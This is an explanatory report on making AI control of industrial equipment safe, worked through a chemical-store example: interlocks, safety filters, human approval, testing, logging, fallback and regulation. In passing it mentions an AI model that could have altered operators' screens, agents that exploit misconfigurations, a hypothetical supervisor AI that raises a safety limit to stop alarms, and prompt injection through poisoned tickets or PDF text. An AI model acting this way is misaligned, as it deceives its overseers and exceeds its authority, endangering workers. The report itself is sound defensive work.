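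The store's outside door avoids this problem because its push bar opens it from the inside whatever the lock does. Corridor doors could have push bars too. If they can't, the fire alarm should cut the power to fail-safe locks through its own wire, so that no command from the AI can override it. The lock command could also expire after five minutes unless a person renews it, although an intruder could wait that long.

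For a similar reason, a lift has an interlock that keeps its doors shut while it moves. Auto GCAS has several interlocks, which stop it from pulling up during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a system it relies on has failed. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. This order proved critical to its acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

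In air defence, switching a battery to automatic fire counts as arming it, and the Patriot's errors in 2003 show the harm a wrong activation can do. For every command on the list, the designer should ask who would be hurt if the AI gave it at the worst moment. If both the command and its opposite could kill someone, the AI shouldn't be able to give either without an interlock or a person's approval.

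### Google's cooling system and what followed

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, August 2018) describes a working Google system with most of these checks. Every five minutes, an AI in the cloud read thousands of sensors in a data centre and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and those that broke the operators' limits, then sent the best of the rest to the data centre. The local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.

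If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically moved to a neutral state. Operators could also end AI control at any time, which returned the site to its conventional rules, much as in Simplex. An attacker who took over the AI in the cloud could have skipped the first check but not the second, local one. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local system rejected a command, so it is hard to judge how much the local check contributed.

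The AI improved on the data centres' past energy efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months. Google had restricted it to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. An earlier version, which only made recommendations, had saved around 40% of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), though that figure may not be comparable with the 30%.

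Google and DeepMind then tried a similar method in other companies' buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report live trials with the building systems company Trane at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. It chose 12 settings every five minutes, and the building's control system could change any unsafe ones before passing them to the equipment.

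Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the AI's commands stayed within limits, but they could only predict whether later sensor readings would. A program can always refuse a water temperature setting below 5°C, for example, but it can't be certain that the building will stay cool enough. A small number of violations of the sensor limits were allowed in the trials. That may be acceptable when only comfort is at stake, but a site that stores solvent also needs an independent shutdown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

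Learned control has since spread to other equipment, including four gas turbines and four large Chinese coal-fired power plants listed in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024). *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14 to 21% from a learned controller at a production data centre in 2025. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says operators increasingly use AI for cooling, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may reveal little about what another site would save. Public accounts don't make clear whether Google still runs the 2018 system in its original form.

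The newest systems also act faster. In March 2026, Phaidra (2026) announced an AI agent that sends settings to the liquid-cooling units of data centres that run AI models. Conventional controllers there respond to a temperature change after three to five minutes, while the agent uses the computers' power draw to respond in under ten seconds. The company says this made temperature overshoots 75 to 80% smaller, and that it is extending the agents to the liquid-cooled data centres of CoreWeave, a cloud company. These are the vendor's figures, but if they are right, the agent acts too fast for a person to approve each command, so any check would have to be automatic.

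### Asking a person first

Google's operators originally reviewed the AI's recommendations and carried them out themselves, but they told the developers that this took too much effort. A system that issues a command every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day. Human approval therefore suits rare commands, or a trial period like the six months at Yokkaichi.

The guard also needs enough time to decide. If a leak will bring the store's vapour to 40% in five minutes and the guard needs four minutes to get back to the desk, only one minute is left for the decision, so the supervisor should increase ventilation without waiting. A request to disarm the yard alarm can wait all night. If nobody answers, a protective command should normally go ahead, while a command that weakens a defence should lapse.

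People may also approve a wrong command, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had learned in training to trust the system, and had about a minute to decide. In the mock-up with the hidden PDF text, the engineer had clicked "always accept". Hobbs and colleagues cite research finding that people at first assume a machine is perfect, but quickly lose trust once it makes errors. A guard might therefore approve bad commands while the system seems reliable, then reject good ones after it makes errors.

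These examples show how people come to accept wrong advice but not how often they do. The owner can measure how often on site by occasionally adding a wrong request that the system will not carry out even if the guard approves it. Suppose the guard catches 15 out of 20 such requests. If the supervisor makes ten real requests a day and 1% of them are wrong, the guard would approve about nine wrong requests a year at that rate.

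The guard can catch errors only with information that doesn't come from the AI. If the supervisor recommends letting a driver in, the guard needs to view the gate camera directly and look up the order in the company's own records. To check with the haulier, the guard should use a phone number from the company's list, not from the delivery note. If all of this came through the supervisor's summary, the guard would be checking the AI against itself. In Booz Allen's test plant, an AI model reached a position that would probably have let it change what the operators saw.

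The request should also show exactly what the command will change, for how long, and whether anyone has already rejected it. The principal at Kenwood High School, for example, studied the video but missed the cancellation. Once the guard approves the command, the system should carry out only what the guard saw, so that the supervisor can't change it after approval.

### How a filter can fail

A filter also uses sensor readings, so false data injection can mislead both it and the AI. The table shows the tank's true level when the AI requests 0.5 m at every step, with γ = 0.2 and a limit of 10 m.

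| Step | Accurate, current readings | Sensor reads 0.3 m too low | Readings three steps old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.00 m | 9.00 m | 9.00 m |
| 1 | 9.20 m | 9.26 m | 9.20 m |
| 2 | 9.36 m | 9.47 m | 9.40 m |
| 3 | 9.49 m | 9.63 m | 9.60 m |
| 4 | 9.59 m | 9.77 m | 9.80 m |
| 5 | 9.67 m | 9.87 m | 9.96 m |
| 6 | 9.74 m | 9.96 m | Overflows |
| 7 | 9.79 m | Overflows | Overflows |

When the sensor reads too low, the filter works as designed and keeps the reading below 10 m, but the tank still overflows. An independent float switch near the rim, wired to cut the pump's power, would prevent the spill.

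The last column shows the effect of a slow response. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) lists computing time and communication delays as reasons real filters fall short of the ideal. Halving γ to 0.1 would prevent this overflow despite the delay, but the tank would fill more slowly.

A filter's definition of safety may also be incomplete. A filter that checks only a tank's level would pass a command that overheats the tank. Feng and colleagues note that text guardrails for language models don't check whether an action is physically safe, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still cause a dangerous action.

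Even a definition that covers the right quantity can fail mathematically. Valid barrier functions are hard to construct because every safe state must have at least one command that satisfies the condition. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) calls this difficulty a well-known drawback of the method. Suppose rain adds 5 cm per step to an open tank without a drain. At 9.9 m, the condition allows a rise of only 2 cm, so no command can satisfy it. The designer would have to add a drain or stop filling the tank much earlier.

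Finally, an attacker or a fault can disable the filter itself. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex protects a plant only if the simple controller and the switch run in every cycle. If they share an operating system with the AI, one crash can stop all three. Sha proposes building the simple controller into a hardware chip so that it doesn't depend on an operating system. Deliberate tampering is harder to rule out, and Jamshidi and colleagues exclude it from their tests of a fixed list of actions.

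At the store, anyone who takes over the laptop that programs the fan's PLC could raise the maximum target from 10% to 60%. The PLC should therefore accept changes to its limits only when someone turns a physical key, and the SIS must still back it up using its own detectors. The filter should also send a regular "heartbeat" signal, so that the fan returns to its fixed rule if the filter stops. Staff need a way to switch off a malfunctioning filter, but the same switch should also disconnect the AI, because otherwise its commands would reach the fan unchecked.

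## Testing, operating and recovering: official guidance and law

The chemical store's owner can install a sound safety filter and still lose its protection a year later because a contractor has changed a limit or nobody remembers how to run the fan by hand. Official guidance therefore covers a system's whole life. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners treats AI most fully. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the site, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. It covers AI that advises on or controls equipment, while most of the other documents below cover industrial networks in general.

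### Whether the store needs an AI

CISA and its partners want owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job. Their worked example is an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner in the example sets targets in advance, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. The only risk they name in the example is replacing equipment too early, so it offers little help with an AI that controls a hazard.

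The store's supervisor might not pass this assessment. Its main benefit is extra ventilation before deliveries, and a clerk with a timer could provide most of that. The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They don't define a safety decision, but setting a vapour target seems close to one, even with the SIS as a backup. The owner could keep a learned model for the fan and use the language model only for paperwork.

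### What to ask the supplier

Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an Internet connection to work. An owner could therefore acquire AI without choosing to. CISA and its partners recommend a contract that requires the supplier to explain what the AI features do, list the software components and state where the models run. The owner should also ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier, and should be able to switch the AI features off.

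The supplier should also report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Ordinary security notices cover software flaws, and a model that ventilates too little for one particular solvent may not have one. Without this clause, the supplier might not tell anyone about the problem.

The agencies advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially models hosted by outsiders. Network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information stay useful to attackers for years. Even short-lived measurements can persist in a model trained on them.

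### From simulator to plant

CISA and its partners describe testing in stages. Engineers start on equipment built for testing, where crude simulations let them repeat tests quickly. They then move to realistic systems outside production, including real hardware connected to a simulated process. The AI should enter production only after sufficient testing on these realistic systems, and the first period in production also counts as a test.

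For the store, the first stage would use a simulated room, which can include leaks that nobody wants to cause in a real one. The second would use a spare PLC of the same type as the fan's, and might reveal that messages arrive too late. In the third, staff would review the supervisor's recommendations in the real store. This shows what the simulator left out, as the same stage did at Darmstadt.

The guidance doesn't specify how much testing is sufficient, and the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose the supervisor proposes ten targets a day and the staff find nothing unsafe in six months, or 1,800 proposals. If p is the true share of unsafe proposals, the chance of such a clean trial is

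(1 − p)¹⁸⁰⁰

If about 1 in 600 proposals is unsafe, the chance of a clean trial is 5%. A clean trial is therefore compatible with nearly one unsafe proposal in 600, or about one every two months. Showing that unsafe proposals occur less than once a year would take about three years without one, and the result would hold only while conditions stayed the same. Live trials are worth doing, but they can't replace fixed limits on commands.

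Tests of normal operation also reveal little about attacks. The opinion piece in Eurasia Review proposes acceptance tests in which an engineering computer misuses a permitted connection, a remote gateway fails, or an operator's screen shows inconsistent data. The owner would measure whether the equipment blocked the change, whether control stayed stable and how quickly operators noticed the misleading screen. At the store, a tester could use the supervisor's account to request a target of 35% and check that the fan's PLC rejects it.

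### Logs that identify the AI

CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. If the AI used a guard's account, a change it made would look like the guard's decision.

A separate identity shows that the AI gave a command but not why. A hidden instruction in a delivery note, a drifting detector and an outdated model could all produce the same log entry. The store should therefore also record the document, readings and model version that the supervisor used, on a computer where the supervisor can add entries but can't change them.

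Many older controllers record very little, a constraint listed in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. Zero trust means that nobody gains access just by being inside the network, and that defenders assume a breach has happened. The agencies consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply the office version wholesale to industrial equipment, which often runs continuously for decades and may not tolerate active scanning. To make up for poor logs, they suggest collecting event records, engineering files, and network and process data. A recorder on the network next to the fan's PLC could log every new target even if the PLC can't.

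The NSA extended this approach on 8 October 2026 with a zero-trust guidance sheet for defence sites, though its announcement set no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. The sheet warns that adding AI to operational technology gives attackers new openings, Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports.

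In September, NIST released a draft revision of its guide to operational technology security and invited comments until 30 November. The draft applies zero-trust principles to network design and adds material on monitoring, building automation and water systems. NIST's summary of the changes doesn't mention AI. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a separate NIST project that is meant to produce a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

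### When to take control away from the AI

CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds at which a site returns to conventional control, for example when the AI's output falls below a safety or performance limit. They give no values, because these depend on the process. The table shows thresholds the store might choose.

| Trigger | Who or what detects it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and measured vapour differ by more than 3 points for ten minutes | The fan's PLC | Fixed target of 10%, and a message to the guard |
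| The PLC rejects three of the supervisor's commands in a day | The PLC's log | Fixed target until someone finds the cause |
| The supplier updates the model | The technician | Advice only until the tests are repeated |
| The store changes solvent or ventilation | The manager who approves the change | Advice only until the tests are repeated |

The supervisor detects none of these triggers, because a faulty or compromised AI might not report its own condition.

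Reverting to conventional control helps only if that control still works, and in some plants it relies partly on people. The IT Nerd (2026), a technology blog, reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in *New report urges stronger OT security*. Only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. These are respondents' own estimates, and nothing suggests the survey was limited to sites with AI.

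AI could make the problem worse. Before the AI took over at Yokkaichi, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. An operator who joined afterwards may never have done this, unless the plant has staff practise it.

CISA and its partners recommend written procedures for AI failures and training in how to check an AI against other evidence, such as separate sensors or the operator's own senses. Smell is unreliable at the store because people stop noticing a solvent after a while. A better drill would be to run the fan by hand for a day every three months, using a portable gas meter.

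### Human involvement in fast processes

The hardest part of the joint guidance to apply is its advice that owners limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. CISA and its partners also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. This weakens human involvement as a safeguard, because operators can't correct a problem they don't notice in time. Phaidra's cooling agent, for example, is meant to respond in under ten seconds.

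Incident responders have the same difficulty. Participants at a NIST workshop attended by more than 400 people warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The guidance leaves some room for a workable arrangement in which people have authority over the AI's limits but not over each command. Where an AI is changing control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds and independent sensor readings as points at which a person steps in. For fast processes, people can approve the limits and the fallback beforehand, automatic equipment can enforce them, and a person can decide afterwards whether the AI gets control back. This is probably as much authority as a fast process allows, though an owner who reads the guidance literally might not regard it as human involvement.

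### When an agent leaves its task

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 for incidents with AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that use agents can apply them too.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. Their examples include moving physical actuators without authorisation. If the agent acted on a prompt injection or a hidden trigger, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so they do not consider the agent the primary cause.

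Raising the SIS's limit would be a control incident if the store's supervisor did it to get rid of nuisance alarms, but a cyberattack if it was following instructions in a poisoned maintenance ticket. In the first hour the staff probably can't tell which it is, so they should respond to both by cutting the supervisor's write access and checking the limit. The cause matters afterwards, because removing a poisoned ticket won't stop an agent that exceeds its task without one.

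The agencies advise giving agents the least access they need, restricting their network connections to a fixed list, and preparing ways to stop them quickly. They also advise owners to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. This assumption is stronger than the one in the joint guidance from ten months earlier, and the summer's incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents support it. The practices also cover near misses, so at the store, a rejected request for a 60% target should lead to an investigation even though the fan never slowed.

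This guidance is still unfinished. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and there may be another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### Recovering in the right order

CISA and its partners advise owners to plan how they would bypass or replace a failed AI, and to keep a known good state that they can restore, but give no detailed sequence of steps. The zero-trust guide covers backups of data, configuration and system state, and checks on a system's integrity after restoration. NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026) is a draft guide to the same work for manufacturers. The steps below apply these ideas, and lessons from the recorded attacks, to the store.

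1. Stop filling drums and run the fan by hand.
2. Disconnect the supervisor and the supplier's remote connection, then copy the logs before resetting anything.
3. Restore the programs and settings of the fan's PLC and the SIS from a copy kept offline, and restart both.
4. Test every gas detector, then check that the PLC and the screen show the same value as the detector.
5. Reconnect the supervisor last, with a clean copy of its model, without its old notes, and with authority only to advise.

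The second step takes time that a site may not have. The smaller Polish heat and power plant reset its controllers first, which was reasonable because it had homes to heat in winter, but it lost their logs. A plant that sends its logs to another computer every day largely avoids having to choose between restoring service quickly and keeping its logs.

In the third step, the newest backup may not be the safest. The attackers at Petro Rabigh stayed in the network for months, so a backup from July could have contained their changes. The store should keep several older copies and compare them with the version the engineers approved. The restart clears any program hidden in memory, as TRITON's was.

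The fourth step starts at the detector because a screen can be wrong even when everything behind it works. Eurasia Review notes that the Iranian-affiliated attackers who targeted American controllers also altered the information on operators' screens. Suppose the technician releases test gas at 20% of the explosive limit and the screen shows 4%. The technician needs the detector and PLC readings to locate the fault. If both read 20%, the fault lies between the PLC and the screen. If both read 4%, the technician should suspect the detector first.

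Disconnecting equipment can itself cause failures. Eurasia Review describes Australian guidance from September 2026 on isolating vital equipment while keeping essential services running. British guidance recommends testing whether engineering workstations still work when their supporting connections are down. A drill could reveal, before a real emergency, that the technician's laptop has to check a software licence online before it can load a program into the PLC.

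### What the industrial standards cover

Engineers use separate families of standards for attacks and accidental failures. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. It calls for dividing a site into zones and controlling the connections between them, and it defines security levels from 1 to 4 by the type of attacker each is meant to stop. Level 2 is for attackers with generic skills, and level 3 is for those with skills specific to industrial control. The *PLCBench* results suggest that AI is blurring this distinction, at least for writable controllers.

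Part 4-2 of the standard applies these levels to individual components. ISA (2026), the professional society behind the standard, announced that its certification body is working with the NSA on a stricter certification scheme for components in US national security systems. Certification will be an important step before such a system can include a new smart controller. A purchasing rule can therefore make suppliers follow a voluntary standard, and it may help small buyers who can't negotiate their own terms.

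IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which concerns equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. IEC 61511 applies it to safety instrumented systems (SIS) in the process industries. It covers their whole life, from hazard analysis to testing, bypasses and changes, and since its 2016 edition it has required a security risk assessment. Both standards use safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. A level 1 system that acts only occasionally may fail in one in 100 to one in 10 of the cases where it should act, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The store's SIS, which fails in one case in 100, is on the border between levels 1 and 2.

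A learned model fits poorly into this scheme, because engineers must specify what the software should do and verify that it does so. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction at level 2 and above. Relying on testing alone would be slow. By the same calculation as for the trial, showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100 emergencies takes about 300 emergencies without a failure, and level 3 would take about 3,000. Engineers can simulate emergencies, but the result then depends on the simulator.

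Standards for AI in safety functions are at an early stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, describes methods for using AI inside a safety function and for protecting AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions, but it sets no requirements. CISA and its partners write that current AI standards are broadly aimed at ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. The three documents they single out, from the European standards body ETSI, cover the security of AI models and their data, so a model could satisfy all three and still ventilate the store badly.

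### Which rules are binding

The joint guidance is voluntary, as its disclaimer states. BP and several companies that sell security products, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it. The advice on AI is not obviously slanted towards their products, since it begins with the question of whether the owner needs AI at all.

The US government has no binding minimum for the security of operational technology in its own buildings either. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* describes an industry coalition's call for a directive covering the civilian agencies, which rely on this technology in more than 8,000 facilities. The Government Accountability Office found that, two years after the deadline, only seven of the 22 agencies it reviewed had fully met the requirements for inventorying this equipment. An agency can't set fallback thresholds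 for AI in devices it hasn't listed. A CISA directive would not bind private companies.

Some industries have binding rules that apply whether or not a facility uses AI. US nuclear plants must have two alarm stations, and North American grid operators must follow security standards that require recovery plans. American sites with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals must assess the safety effects of a change in technology before making it, which would presumably include giving an AI control of valves. The EU's NIS2 directive requires larger companies in sectors such as energy, water, food and chemicals to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident.

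The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must manage the system's risks, provide for logging and human oversight, and ensure suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. The company using the system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

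These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover, according to a July report in the National Law Review. Until then, an operator in the EU has no duty under these provisions to log what such an AI does, though other laws may require it.

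It is also uncertain which systems count as safety components. The general definition in the 2024 text includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover an AI that only optimises the pressure in a gas network. But the explanatory text on critical infrastructure describes components that protect a system without being necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. That description would exclude the optimiser.

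The chemical store is not on the critical infrastructure list on either reading, because storing solvent is not one of the listed services. Its AI supervisor would not count as high-risk, even though it could expose workers to dangerous vapour, unless it was part of a product that the other safety laws cover.
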